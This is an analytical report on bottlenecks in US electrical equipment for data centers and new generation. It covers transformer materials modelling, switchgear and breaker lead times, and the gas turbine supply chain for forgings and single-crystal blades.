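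Copper isn't scarce in the way that grain-oriented steel is. The United States uses more than 1.5 million tons of refined copper a year, for buildings, cars, electronics and much else. New mines often take well over a decade to open, so a surge in world demand mainly raises the price, and the users who value copper least cut back. But few plants make the finished conductor that large transformer windings require, which is a bundle of insulated strands. US copper tariffs of up to 50 percent also raise the cost.

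Of the other materials, the dense pressboard in large transformers has the fewest suppliers. The Swiss company Weidmann is the best known. Insulating oil is less of a concern because refiners can clean and resell used oil.

### The Johns Hopkins study

Yao and Dvorkin tried to measure how far materials could limit the growth of the US grid by 2030. They released a preprint in April 2026 and published the study in *Cell Reports Sustainability* that November. It covers transformers and the electronics that convert power for solar and wind farms, batteries, electric car chargers and data centers. They measure all of this equipment in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), each equal to 1,000 MVA.

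The first part is a stock-and-flow model. It estimates how much equipment the country has installed in each past year, then how much it must buy each year:

purchases = equipment for new plants and loads + equipment wearing out that year

The model estimates wear for each type of equipment using a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for how the risk of failure changes with age. The share of units that have failed by age t is 1 − exp[−(t/α)^β]. For transformers, the revised preprint sets α at 49.6 years and β at 4.6, which implies that half fail by about age 46. In a pessimistic version, half fail by age 39. For backup power units in data centers, half fail in less than nine years.

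The second part converts quantities of equipment into quantities of materials. Yao and Dvorkin averaged published inventories of the materials in each type of equipment. Conventional transformers contain 1,030 tons of steel and 66.1 tons of copper per GVA, while data center transformers contain 446 tons of steel and 280 tons of copper per GVA. They also assume that each gigawatt of new generation needs 5.67 GVA of conventional transformers: 1.1 to step up the voltage, 2.25 for transmission and 2.32 for distribution. Each gigawatt of data center load needs another 1.25 GVA of transformers inside the campus. For a 1 GW data center with 1 GW of new generation to supply it, these coefficients give the following totals.

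*Materials in the transformers for 1 GW of data center load and 1 GW of new generation, calculated from the revised preprint's coefficients*

| | Capacity (GVA) | Steel (tons) | Copper (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional transformers | 5.67 | 5,840 | 375 |
| Data center transformers | 1.25 | 557 | 351 |
| **Total** | **6.92** | **6,397** | **725** |

The data center's own transformers make up 18 percent of the capacity but contain 48 percent of the copper. The estimate assumes the data center uses the utility's distribution transformers, but a campus fed at 345 kV does not. It has its own substation, where the Argonne design would put about 3.5 GVA of transformers for each gigawatt of computing, so the total is not obviously too high.

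The third part estimates how much material will be available. Yao and Dvorkin used EXIOBASE, a database of what each industry in each country buys from the others, to trace metals into the manufacture of electrical machinery. They assigned 4.6 percent of those flows to grid equipment, based on that equipment's share of the wider industry in US manufacturing surveys, and projected the flows to 2030. An optimization model then divides the available metal among types of equipment. It first allocates metal to complete sets of equipment in fixed proportions. When that is no longer possible, it prioritizes conventional transformers, then equipment for power plants, and then equipment for data centers and car chargers.

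Electricity demand grows by 1.8 percent a year in the baseline scenario and by 2.8 percent in the high-growth scenario. The high-growth scenario also assumes that by 2030 developers finish every data center now under construction or in advanced planning, along with 30 percent of those in early planning. The trade-disruption case removes 70 percent of the materials that come from countries outside a list of US allies, trade partners and neutral states.

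*Projected US equipment shortfalls in 2030, from the revised preprint*

| Scenario | All equipment | Conventional transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 120.3 GVA (16.0%) | None |
| High growth | 269.6 GVA (28.5%) | 107.3 GVA (14.5%) |
| High growth, shorter equipment lives | 274.1 GVA (28.6%) | 92.7 GVA (12.6%) |
| High growth, trade disruption | 342.6 GVA (36.2%) | 184.7 GVA (25.0%) |
| High growth, dynamic transformer ratings | 193.9 GVA (22.3%) | 33.4 GVA (5.0%) |

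In the revised preprint, shortages begin in 2027, when copper use reaches 100 percent of the available supply. By 2030, under high growth, steel use reaches 96.7 percent of supply and nickel use reaches 93.0 percent. Even in the baseline, the country lacks half of the data center transformers and 65 percent of the backup power units it needs in 2027. Assuming shorter equipment lives slightly reduces the 2030 shortfall of conventional transformers, but only because it moves some replacements to before 2025.

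Dynamic rating lets operators load a transformer above its fixed rating when sensors show that it is running cool. Yao and Dvorkin assume that this would cut the need for transformers by 10 percent. Under high growth, the shortfall shrinks by 73.9 GVA, which is a tenth of the 738.8 GVA demand for conventional transformers, so the reduction follows directly from the assumption. Dynamic rating may help less at an AI campus, where the load is high at almost all hours and the transformers have little time to cool.

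Two news stories about the journal article, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) and *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), report that data centers could cause up to two-thirds of the shortfall. The revised preprint does not include this figure. In its high-growth case, equipment inside data centers and car chargers makes up only 15 percent of the 2030 gap, so the two-thirds presumably also counts the power plants and grid equipment that data centers require.

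Tuddenham also reports a 30 percent shortage of "other critical grid equipment", rising to 36 percent with a trade disruption. These figures closely match the revised preprint's totals for all equipment, including transformers. The revised preprint implies a 78 percent shortfall under high growth for everything except conventional transformers. The news reports probably mislabeled the totals, unless the journal version changed the results.

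Dvorkin told Newsweek that transformer shortages were likely by 2030 even without the fastest growth in demand. In the revised preprint's baseline, shortages by then are likely only for data center transformers. The baseline looks closer to current forecasts. Chen Li reports that the EIA's November 2026 outlook projects consumption growth of 2.1 percent in 2026 and 1.5 percent in 2027. That averages 1.8 percent a year.

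### Can materials stand in for factories?

Yao and Dvorkin model equipment supply as limited by the availability of materials because manufacturers keep data on factory capacity private. They acknowledge that a lack of workers, parts or plant capacity could make real shortages worse than in their model. The Department of Energy lists labor and components, as well as materials, among the causes of the transformer shortage.

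This omission seems serious, because the model shows no equipment shortage in 2025 or 2026, even though American buyers in 2025 were already waiting more than two years for power transformers. If there was enough metal that year, the factories and their parts suppliers were most likely holding up deliveries.

The 2027 start date for the shortage is also doubtful. In the baseline, demand for equipment roughly doubles in one year, from 254 GVA in 2026 to 504 GVA in 2027, while actual US demand for power transformers took about six years to double. A smoother path to the same 2030 total would probably change when the shortage begins.

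The model's copper limit is based on how much the industry has bought in the past, not on how much copper exists. In the revised preprint, the copper used to make grid equipment rises by only 11 percent between 2024 and 2030, from 8,280 to 9,200 tons, while demand for the equipment more than triples. These projections make a shortage in the model almost certain. The tonnages are also inconsistent. At 66.1 tons per GVA, the 631.5 GVA of conventional transformers built in the model in 2030 under high growth would contain about 41,700 tons of copper, more than four times the 9,200 tons projected for that year. Yao and Dvorkin do not explain the difference.

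Even 41,700 tons is less than 3 percent of the copper the United States uses in a year. The model has no prices, so transformer makers cannot outbid other buyers for the rest, and it does not let them switch from copper to aluminum. In reality, they could pay much more. At $15,000 a ton, the 725 tons in the worked example would cost about $11 million, for a campus that costs tens of billions. The trade tables also trace materials used by American manufacturers, and the model does not seem to count the metal in imported finished transformers.

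Prices would also change which buyers face shortages. In the model, data centers receive transformers last, but Dvorkin expects the opposite in practice. He told Fortune that transformers will go first "to whoever can pay the highest premium", and warned that small utilities may lose out to data center companies. The model's large shortfalls of data center transformers therefore don't reliably predict what AI developers will face. Utilities and their customers are more likely to bear the higher cost.

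The trade-disruption case is more useful as a warning because it shows that the United States relies on imports even if the tonnages are inexact. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* estimates that disruptions to key components could cut the grid-connected capacity available by 2030 by 7 to 31 percent. This range does not confirm the Johns Hopkins figures, because RAND studied components and their suppliers rather than raw metals, and measured power capacity rather than missing equipment. It does suggest that the damage depends heavily on which supplier fails.

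The model treats all steel as a single material. The trade tables show the United States supplying about 79 percent of the steel for its grid equipment in 2030, but that total combines the ordinary plate in tanks and frames, which many mills can make, with grain-oriented steel, which only Butler makes in the United States. If Butler closed for a year, the model's steel supply would barely change, but American transformer factories would have to import all of their core steel or stop building cores.

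## Switchgear and circuit breakers

Circuit breakers connect every transformer on a campus to the surrounding lines and equipment, so a large data center needs thousands of breakers. Standard medium- and low-voltage switchgear usually arrives within a year of being ordered, much sooner than a large transformer. High-voltage breakers for the substation have taken three years or more.

### How a breaker stops a current

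In a short circuit, current bypasses the load and takes a path with almost no resistance. The main thing limiting it is the impedance of the transformer upstream, meaning its opposition to alternating current. One of the 50 MVA transformers in the Argonne design carries about 2,100 amperes at 13.8 kV under full load. If its impedance is 10 percent, a typical value, the fault current is:

fault current = full-load current / impedance = 2,100 / 0.10 = 21,000 amperes

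The forces between conductors rise with the square of the current, so at ten times the normal current they are a hundred times stronger and can bend copper bars.

A protective relay, a small computer wired to current sensors, detects the surge and trips the breaker. A spring or other mechanism pulls two metal contacts apart, but the current keeps flowing through the gap as an arc, a channel of gas or metal vapor hot enough to conduct. On a 60 hertz grid, the current passes through zero 120 times a second, and the arc briefly goes out each time. If the gap regains its insulating strength faster than the voltage across it rises, the current stays off. Otherwise the arc forms again and lasts at least another 8 milliseconds. High-voltage breakers typically interrupt the current in two or three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds.

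Most high-voltage breakers blow sulfur hexafluoride (SF6) through the arc. This gas captures free electrons, which makes it a much better insulator than air. Medium-voltage breakers mostly use vacuum interrupters, which are sealed ceramic bottles with almost no gas inside. The arc in a vacuum consists of metal vapor from the contacts, which condenses within microseconds when the alternating current passes through zero. A gap of about a centimeter is then enough to keep the arc from restarting. Low-voltage breakers work in ordinary air and drive the arc into a stack of metal plates that split and cool it.

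A high-voltage breaker is a separate machine standing outdoors in the substation. Medium-voltage switchgear is a row of steel cabinets containing breakers, relays and copper bars. Low-voltage switchgear looks similar but handles larger currents. A 2.5 MW block of computing draws about 3,000 amperes at 480 volts, which requires 4,000-ampere equipment with the usual safety margin.

### Why data centers use so many breakers

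Each 2.5 MW block in the Argonne design needs ten large low-voltage breakers: one for the transformer, one for the generator, and two for each of the four UPS units, one on either side. A gigawatt of computing would need 4,000, not counting bypass circuits or the smaller breakers that feed the racks.

Duplicate power paths raise the number of breakers further. Many operators supply each rack from two separate paths, either of which can carry the whole load. A hall with 15 MW of computing could run on six blocks with 60 large breakers, but full duplication takes 12 blocks and 120 breakers. A cheaper arrangement puts the blocks in groups of four, loaded so that any three can carry the group. The same hall then needs eight blocks and 80 breakers.

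Substations have extra breakers so that a crew can repair any breaker without cutting off a line or transformer. In a common layout, three breakers serve every two circuits, so four lines and four transformers need 12 breakers instead of eight.

Demand is rising quickly. Hubbell, an American supplier, reported that data center purchases of electrical equipment were up 80 percent since 2025 (Penrod, 2026). Wood Mackenzie forecasts that the largest data centers' demand for panel boards, the cabinets that hold smaller breakers, will grow from 5,111 units in 2025 to more than 30,500 in 2030 (SolarQuarter, 2026). It expects similar growth for medium-voltage switchgear.

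### How long buyers wait

The most detailed figures for high-voltage breakers are three years old. Wood Mackenzie found an average lead time of 151 weeks in the fourth quarter of 2023, more than double that of a year earlier. The Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that transmits power in the western states, asked manufacturers about lead times that December. Its *Supply chains impact power transmission systems* reports that waits had risen from six months to 4.5 years for breakers of 245 kV and below, and to 5.5 years for those of 345 kV and above.

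WAPA probably faced longer waits than most buyers because federal rules made it purchase through small contractors, while some manufacturers were refusing new customers and reserving capacity for existing utility customers. Waits may have fallen since then, as they have for transformers, but there is little sign that they have returned to six months. The National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* lists breakers among the items that constrain utility schedules and cites a July 2026 review by the lender CoBank, which found waits of three or four years for some grid equipment.

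Recent figures for lead times on medium- and low-voltage switchgear conflict. Wood Mackenzie put the average for all switchgear at 44 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, down from 47 in the first. A year later, *Supply chain* (2026), by the construction consultancy Linesight, reported further improvement, with lead times from the low 30s to 40 weeks for much of the market in the Americas. It reported similar or slightly shorter waits in Asia and the Gulf, where more of the factories are local.

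Builders report longer waits for switchgear. The contractor Skanska gives a single range of 60 to 100 weeks for switchgear and pad-mounted transformers, according to Construction Digital's *Capacity Crunch Defines Construction Market Outlook* (2026). McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* says medium-voltage switchgear can take 80 weeks. The Texas contractor Linbeck reports sharply longer waits, especially for 4,000-ampere panels, in its *Q1 2026 Subcontractor/Supply Chain Pulse* (2026), and blames data centers and new metering requirements in the electrical code. *The constraints that cause lead time delays for data centers* (Driver, 2026) gives the longest waits, citing contractors' reports of two to three years for medium-voltage equipment built to data center specifications. Driver works for Giga Energy, an equipment vendor that benefits when customers order early.

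*Reported lead times for breakers and switchgear*

| Equipment | Source | Date | Lead time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage breakers | Wood Mackenzie | Q4 2023 | 151 weeks | US average |
| High-voltage breakers, 345 kV and above | WAPA | December 2023 | 5.5 years | One buyer's inquiries |
| Medium-voltage switchgear for data centers | Driver | Early 2026 | Nearly 2–3 years | Contractors' reports |
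| Medium- and low-voltage switchgear | Linesight | Q2 2026 | Low 30s to 40 weeks | Typical, Americas |
| Switchgear and pad-mounted transformers | Construction Digital | Summer 2026 | 60–100 weeks | One contractor's range |
| Standard low-voltage switchboards | Driver | Early 2026 | About 52 weeks | Contractors' reports |
| Low-voltage switchboards with heavy-duty breakers | Driver | Early 2026 | Over 84 weeks | Contractors' reports |

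Some of the disagreement probably arises because buyers are ordering different products. Linesight's figures describe fairly standard products, and its clients include large developers who order repeatedly. Voltage may matter too. In its tariff analysis, Wood Mackenzie counts 16 to 75 kV switchgear as high-voltage, which would include the 34.5 kV equipment on many large campuses. It estimated that US demand exceeded supply in 2025 by 36 percent for high-voltage switchgear and 15 percent for medium-voltage. But over the year to March 2025, prices rose less for high-voltage switchgear (2 percent) than for medium-voltage (5 percent).

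A 40-week wait for switchgear fits easily within an 18-to-36-month construction schedule if the developer orders at the start. A wait of 100 weeks, or 23 months, would delay only the faster projects. But Abilene's first two buildings had power within a year, and a developer building at that pace has to order switchgear before breaking ground.

### What limits production

Each three-phase vacuum breaker needs at least three interrupters. Manufacturers braze the ceramic, contacts and flexible metal bellows together in vacuum furnaces, and each batch takes many hours. A tiny leak ruins the interrupter, so a new supplier has to prove that its seals will last for decades. Many switchgear assemblers buy interrupters from the few companies that make them.

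Manufacturers are replacing SF6 as the insulating gas in high-voltage breakers. SF6 warms the climate about 24,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The European Union began restricting its use in new medium-voltage switchgear in 2026, with later dates for higher voltages, and California is phasing out new SF6 equipment in stages. MarketPublishers, a seller of market research, says the EU rules are pushing buyers toward other designs. Manufacturers now offer vacuum breakers insulated with dry air at up to about 145 kV, and at higher voltages they mostly use gas mixtures containing a fluoronitrile. 3M, the original supplier of the fluoronitrile, announced in 2022 that it would stop supplying it by the end of 2025. Replacing SF6 also takes up the time of engineers and test laboratories, because companies must develop the new breakers while still building the old ones.

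The gas is held in cast or welded metal housings that must not leak, and a foundry needs new molds and trial castings before it can supply a new design. The high-voltage breakers common in the United States also have six bushings each. In Patel's interview, the head of Trench Group says insulators are the main bottleneck for its high-voltage components. Trench bought an insulator business from Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen to secure its supply.

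Relays and other electronics can delay an otherwise finished cabinet even though they are a small part of its cost. Utilities often standardize on one brand, and an assembler can't substitute another without redoing the settings and wiring. Penrod reports that Hubbell had a temporary shortage of meter components in 2026, which it expected to resolve by the end of the year.

Breakers from new factories or with new designs must pass tests before anyone will buy them. To certify a breaker, a laboratory makes it interrupt its full rated fault current several times, and few laboratories can supply that much power at high voltage. Utilities then run their own approvals. *Solving the Gridlock*, by the American energy think tank RMI, finds that utilities' preferred-supplier lists make it hard for new manufacturers to get certified.

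Assemblers build most switchgear to the customer's layout. Engineers draw the cabinet arrangement and wait for approval, and workers then bend the copper bars, run the control wires by hand and test the whole row. Lead times for reclosers, the breakers on distribution lines that switch themselves back on after a brief fault, give a rough idea of how much time customization adds. The manufacturer Southern States (2026) promises standard models in 18 weeks and non-standard ones in 24.

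Southern States credits expansions completed in 2025 for its shorter waits. Switchgear lead times have stayed far below those for transformers, probably because assembly mostly needs floor space and trained electricians, not drying ovens that take years to get. Wood Mackenzie counted only about $0.9 billion in announced projects for switchgear and breakers between 2023 and 2025, half the amount for transformers. Switchgear prices were still rising in 2026, by 9 percent over a year, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield in Contractor's *Construction Commodity Prices Jump 13.3% as Materials Take Over Cost Pressure*.

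### Manufacturers and the Chinese share

Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova lead the market for high-voltage breakers outside China. Schneider Electric, Eaton, ABB and Siemens are the largest suppliers at medium and low voltage. IBISWorld also lists Mitsubishi Electric, Brazil's WEG and the smaller Industrial Electric Mfg. among the top vendors in the United States. GE Vernova is expanding its switchgear plant at Charleroi, Pennsylvania, and Hitachi is spending $70 million on high-voltage components elsewhere in the state, according to *Investment by Grid Equipment Makers Could Ease Shortage* (Lovely, 2026).

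The United States imports more switchgear than it exports. RMI says that American imports of grid equipment come mainly from Mexico, Southeast Asia and Europe, with some direct and indirect exposure to China. Zhou, writing in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, calls China the world's top manufacturer of electrical equipment for data center power systems, but that ranking doesn't measure China's share of American purchases. That share is hard to calculate reliably for switchgear because customs categories mix it with household switches, plugs and control panels, and don't identify Chinese parts inside a cabinet assembled in Mexico. Those parts probably include vacuum interrupters, since Chinese companies such as Baoguang are among the largest producers. Restrictions on Chinese equipment could therefore affect suppliers that import nothing directly from China.

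### Factory-built power modules

A power module combines switchgear, a UPS and often a transformer on a steel frame or in a container. Workers wire and test it in a factory, then ship it to the site, where a crew sets it on a foundation and connects the cables. This moves much of the electrical work off the construction site and allows it to be done while other crews are still putting up the building.

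A factory-built module still needs every breaker and transformer that a conventional electrical room would. Suppose switchgear takes 44 weeks to arrive and 16 weeks to install on site, for a total of 60. If a module factory needs eight weeks for assembly and testing and the site crew needs three, the total is 55 weeks (the installation times are assumptions). The module saves only five weeks, and a single late component can hold up the whole unit. Linesight finds that component shortages limit how much modules can speed up delivery, and that module prices have risen faster than prices for separate equipment such as UPS units.

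Modules are in wide commercial use in 2026, and Linesight tracks their prices and lead times alongside those of ordinary equipment. They do not shorten the wait for standby generators. Large generators have lead times of 100 to 105 weeks in the Americas, more than twice as long as those of standard switchgear.

### Direct current and solid-state transformers

In a conventional building, the UPS converts alternating current to direct current for its batteries and then back to alternating current, and power supplies in the racks convert it to direct current again. The 800-volt design converts the power to direct current once, before it reaches the racks. Batteries can connect to the direct-current supply with simpler electronics, and a one-megawatt rack draws only 1,250 amperes. The design eliminates much of the 480-volt switchgear, the alternating-current power supplies in the racks, and the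 UPS stage that converts direct current back to alternating current.

A campus that distributes direct current needs a different kind of breaker. Unlike alternating current, direct current doesn't pass through zero on its own, so the breaker has to force it to zero, for example by stretching the arc until its voltage exceeds the supply's. Semiconductor switches can interrupt the current in microseconds without an arc, but they cost more and waste some power as heat whenever current flows. The campus also keeps its medium-voltage switchgear.

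Lower-voltage versions are already in commercial use. Chinese operators have run data centers on 240-volt direct current for more than a decade. The 800-volt version has not reached full-scale production as of late 2026, and NVIDIA is targeting 2027.

A conventional transformer and a rectifier, which converts alternating current to direct, can supply the 800 volts. A solid-state transformer would replace both. Its semiconductor switches chop the incoming power into pulses at perhaps 20,000 hertz, pass them through a small transformer and convert the result to direct current. The core can be small because the volts per turn rise with frequency. Even if the core material limits the flux density to 0.3 tesla instead of 1.7, a 20,000 hertz core needs only about one-sixtieth of the cross-section of a 60 hertz core. The core is made of ferrite or a similar material instead of grain-oriented steel,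 but the device needs high-voltage semiconductors, control electronics and cooling.

Solid-state transformers appear to be in pilots and early orders. RMI includes solid-state equipment among the next-generation technologies it wants federal programs to help test and bring to market. Even if solid-state transformers succeed, they would mainly replace the transformers at the building rather than the large ones in the substation, and the building transformers seldom determine when a data center is finished.

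## Gas turbines

A developer that can't get enough power from the grid can build its own gas-fired plant, and a utility that agrees to serve a large campus often builds one too. These plants need gas turbines, and large ones take about five years to arrive, roughly twice the average wait for a power transformer. In POWER Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for utilities, identifies the two main bottlenecks as the blades in the hottest part of the turbine and the forgings that make up the rotor.

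### How a gas turbine works

A compressor with alternating rows of spinning and fixed blades draws in air and squeezes it to perhaps 20 times atmospheric pressure. Natural gas burns in that air in the combustor. The hot gas expands through the turbine section and spins its blades, which turn a shaft that drives both the compressor and an electrical generator. The compressor uses about half the power the turbine section produces.

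In an idealized machine, the power left over for the generator is proportional to:

T_gas × (1 − 1/x) − T_air × (x − 1)

T_gas is the temperature of the gas entering the turbine section and T_air is the temperature of the outside air, both in kelvin. The factor x is the pressure ratio raised to the power 0.286, or about 2.35 at a ratio of 20. On a 15-degree day, raising the gas temperature from 1,300 to 1,500 degrees Celsius increases output by 22 percent, because the compressor needs no more power than before. Manufacturers have therefore kept raising the temperature, which requires special nickel alloys, intricate cooling and advanced coatings, according to engineers at Penn State.

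A simple-cycle plant releases its exhaust into the air at around 600 degrees. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia rates one mid-sized model at 78 MW and 36.9 percent efficiency in simple cycle, according to POWER Magazine's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*. The model's smallest combined-cycle arrangement produces 120 MW. If that arrangement pairs one gas turbine with one steam turbine, it generates 54 percent more electricity from the same fuel, at about 57 percent efficiency.

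Combined-cycle plants take longer to build than simple-cycle plants because they add steam equipment. In *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, Luckow (2026) finds that US developers increasingly choose simple-cycle and small combined-cycle plants because they can finish them sooner. However, simple-cycle plants use more of the scarce gas turbines. A 600 MW plant needs eight of Ansaldo's turbines if it has no steam equipment, compared with five if it does.

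### Rotor forgings

The rotor is the shaft and the discs that hold the blades. On a 60 hertz grid, a large rotor turns 3,600 times a minute. At that speed, a 10-kilogram blade mounted 1.2 meters from the axis pulls outward with a force equal to the weight of about 174 metric tons. Each disc has to hold dozens of blades for decades, and a disc that bursts can wreck the whole machine.

To make a disc, a forge melts alloy steel, or a nickel alloy for the hottest positions, and casts an ingot that can weigh many tons. A huge hydraulic press squeezes the hot ingot repeatedly to close voids and break up coarse crystals. After the disc is heat-treated and machined, inspectors use ultrasound to look for hidden flaws. If they find a serious one, the forge may have to start over.

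Bobby Noble, who manages EPRI's gas turbine research, told Utility Dive in April 2026 that very few places in the world can forge extremely large components. He gave this as one reason small turbines arrive sooner. Many of the forges already supply several turbine makers, so a turbine maker that signs up another forge may take capacity from a competitor. The same presses also make generator shafts and reactor parts. American buyers have few domestic options. In *Metal steam turbine blade shows cutting edge potential*, a 2023 article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a researcher at the lab says that US suppliers could not provide small batches of castings and forgings heavier than 100 or 200 pounds.

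### Hot-section blades

The gas reaches the first row of turbine blades at around 1,500 degrees Celsius, while the nickel superalloys in the blades start to melt at about 1,300. The blades survive because manufacturers cast each one as a single crystal, cool it from the inside and coat it with ceramic.

Hot metal under load slowly stretches, a process called creep, and cracks often start at the boundaries between crystals. A turbine blade made of a single crystal has no such boundaries. To cast one, a foundry makes a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels and molds wax around it in the shape of the blade. Workers dip the wax in ceramic slurry to build up a shell, then melt the wax out. They pour molten superalloy into the shell, which stands on a chilled copper plate in a vacuum furnace. A machine then slowly lowers the shell out of the heat, so the metal freezes from the bottom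 up. Many crystals form at first, but a narrow spiral passage lets only one through to fill the blade.

The shell moves down by a few millimeters a minute, so a 30-centimeter blade takes around two hours to solidify. Power station blades are much larger than jet engine blades and cool less evenly, which makes stray crystals more likely. Technicians X-ray the castings and scrap the bad ones. A foundry that raised its share of good blades from 60 to 75 percent (invented figures) would ship 25 percent more without buying another furnace.

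After casting, a caustic solution dissolves the ceramic core, leaving channels that wind through the blade. Air from the compressor flows through them and out of tiny holes, spreading a cooler film over the surface. If the core shifts during casting, one wall comes out too thin and the blade is useless. Another shop then coats the blade with an oxidation-resistant metal, then with a few tenths of a millimeter of zirconia, a ceramic that can keep the metal cooler by 100 degrees or more.

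Only a few companies can cast single-crystal blades at scale, and Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* (2026) calls this the industry's critical bottleneck. The best-known, Howmet Aerospace and Precision Castparts, also cast blades for jet engines. The overlap with jet engine production is greatest for aeroderivative turbines, which manufacturers adapt from jet engines. EPRI says these turbines compete with commercial aviation for parts and factory capacity.

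### Why approving a new supplier is slow

A turbine maker approves a supplier separately for each part. The foundry makes trial castings, and the turbine maker cuts some up to test the metal. A creep test can run for 10,000 hours (nearly 14 months), and the first approved blades may still need a trial in a working turbine. EPRI says the process is hardest for single-crystal blades and exotic alloys.

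Adding suppliers quickly is risky because a bad part often shows its faults only after it enters service, when its origin is hard to trace. EPRI researchers have found differences between vendors by studying patterns in serial numbers. They also vibrate parts and compare their resonances with those of defect-free parts. In a March 2026 column for Utility Dive, Noble warns that bringing in new suppliers too quickly could shorten the life of components for years afterward.

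Over the past decade, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have taken 90 percent of orders for heavy-duty turbines, the large machines built for power stations, according to pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026). RAND judged that power generation equipment was generally more exposed to disruption in 2025 than transmission equipment, partly because the markets for generation equipment are more concentrated.

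EPRI says manufacturers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades, which crews then install at the site. A contractor can set the casing on its foundation and connect the pipes while waiting for the missing parts. This keeps the project on schedule only if the rotor arrives before that work is finished. A turbine's delivery date can therefore be misleading about when the plant will run.

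The supply of these parts may be improving. In August 2026, Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, told analysts that the company had made substantial progress on forgings and castings, which had been a concern six to nine months earlier. He still expected several more quarters of "teething pains". Bruch was describing only his own company's suppliers.

### The Oak Ridge report and other counts of orders

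Worldwide gas turbine orders rose 72 percent in 2025 to about 103 GW, and waits for some large turbines exceeded five years, according to market analysis presented at a workshop in spring 2026 and reported by The Vanguard USA. About 70 people attended the workshop, which was held in Knoxville. ORNL, the National Energy Technology Laboratory and the Gas Turbine Association summarized it in a report on the turbine supply chain, which ORNL announced on October 30, 2026. The three big manufacturers and Solar Turbines, which makes smaller machines, helped organize the workshop, so the report partly reflects the views of companies that would gain from public support for their suppliers.

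EPRI's count is very close, at 846 turbines and 100.3 GW in 2025, up from 399 turbines and 58.2 GW in 2024. Capacity rose by 72 percent here too, so the two counts may draw on the same order data. The average turbine shrank from 146 to 119 MW. Luckow also puts the world total above 100 GW. The counts differ more for the United States, where EPRI finds 43.1 GW of orders and Luckow 51 GW.

The Oak Ridge report lists cobalt, yttrium, hafnium, rhenium and tungsten carbide as materials of concern. Rhenium slows creep in superalloys, and yttrium stabilizes the zirconia coating. EPRI's experts told POWER Magazine that raw materials were generally available and the problem was price, since battery makers now compete for cobalt. Both can be true, because a turbine needs so little yttrium or rhenium that its maker can usually outbid other buyers, but paying more doesn't help if a government blocks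 exports. China has required export licenses for yttrium since April 2025.

Workers are scarce in precision casting, coating and repair engineering, which all take years to learn. The workshop's participants proposed apprenticeships and university partnerships, and also discussed 3D printing, which can form complicated cooling channels without a ceramic core. At first, printing seems more likely to help with tooling, repairs and smaller parts than with blades, because a printed blade would have to pass the same long tests as a cast one.

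Overhauls use many of the same parts as new turbines. Owners must repair or replace hot-section blades several times during the life of a plant. According to the report, many turbines installed around 2000 are now due for major overhauls. Newer machines will add to this work. GE Vernova has 130 of its largest class, the HA, in service and another 195 under contract, and says each has a major outage every four years when it runs constantly. At that rate, there would be about 33 outages a year now and 81 once all 325 are running.

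Manufacturers have good reason to keep supplying parts for existing turbines because service contracts bring in money for many years. Siemens Energy is adding casting capacity in Tampa, Florida, but Bruch said the vast majority of the parts would go to turbines already in service. A foundry like this would therefore increase the supply of blades more than the supply of new turbines. EPRI says the shortage has also led owners to repair and reuse more old blades.

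### Lead times by size

Noble puts the time from order to delivery at more than five years for large turbines and 18 to 36 months for smaller ones. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) quotes a Mitsubishi executive who also puts the wait at five years or more, up from two just after the pandemic. UA.News' *Batteries have become cheaper than open-cycle gas turbines*, citing TechCrunch, reports waits of two to four years for simple-cycle turbines. Longer figures are mostly upper limits, such as "as many as seven years" in the Department of Energy's *DOE Seeks Input on Gas Turbine Manufacturing to Increase Domestic Energy Production* and up to eight in pv magazine.

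*Reported lead times for gas turbines*

| Equipment | Source | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbines | Noble | March 2026 | Over 5 years |
| Gas turbines, US market | Wood Mackenzie | April 2026 | 6 years |
| Mitsubishi turbines | S&P Global | July 2026 | 5 years or more |
| Simple-cycle turbines | UA.News | October 2026 | 2–4 years |
| Ansaldo's 78 MW turbine | POWER Magazine | July 2026 | First deliveries in 2027 |
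| Smaller turbines | Noble | March 2026 | 18–36 months |

These waits usually cover only the time until delivery. GE Vernova says a heavy-duty turbine may need another 18 months of work at the site, while an aeroderivative can be running in about six months. A heavy-duty machine that ships in 2030 or 2031 would enter service in 2032 or 2033. Oil & Gas 360 (2026) cites a BloombergNEF figure of five years for new combined-cycle plants in 2025, up from three and a half in 2023, but this covers the whole plant and isn't directly comparable with the table.

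Wood Mackenzie forecast in February 2026 that gas turbine lead times would start to fall by 2027 as manufacturers add capacity, The Vanguard USA reports. The firm then put the average at almost five years, up from about two in 2021. In its April report, the firm gives a lead time of six years and warns that supply problems will affect American power projects well into the next decade. The two forecasts are compatible, because lead times that start falling from six years will still be long in 2030.

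The forecast depends mainly on future orders. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the world's factories can build 60 to 70 GW of turbines a year, and Luckow expects capacity to grow by roughly 30 percent by 2030, which would bring it to 78 to 91 GW. Mitsubishi expects orders to average about 70 GW a year over the next five years. At that rate, factories would soon begin to clear the queue. Siemens Energy puts the yearly market for turbines above 10 MW at 110 to 120 GW. If orders stay that high, the queue will keep growing.

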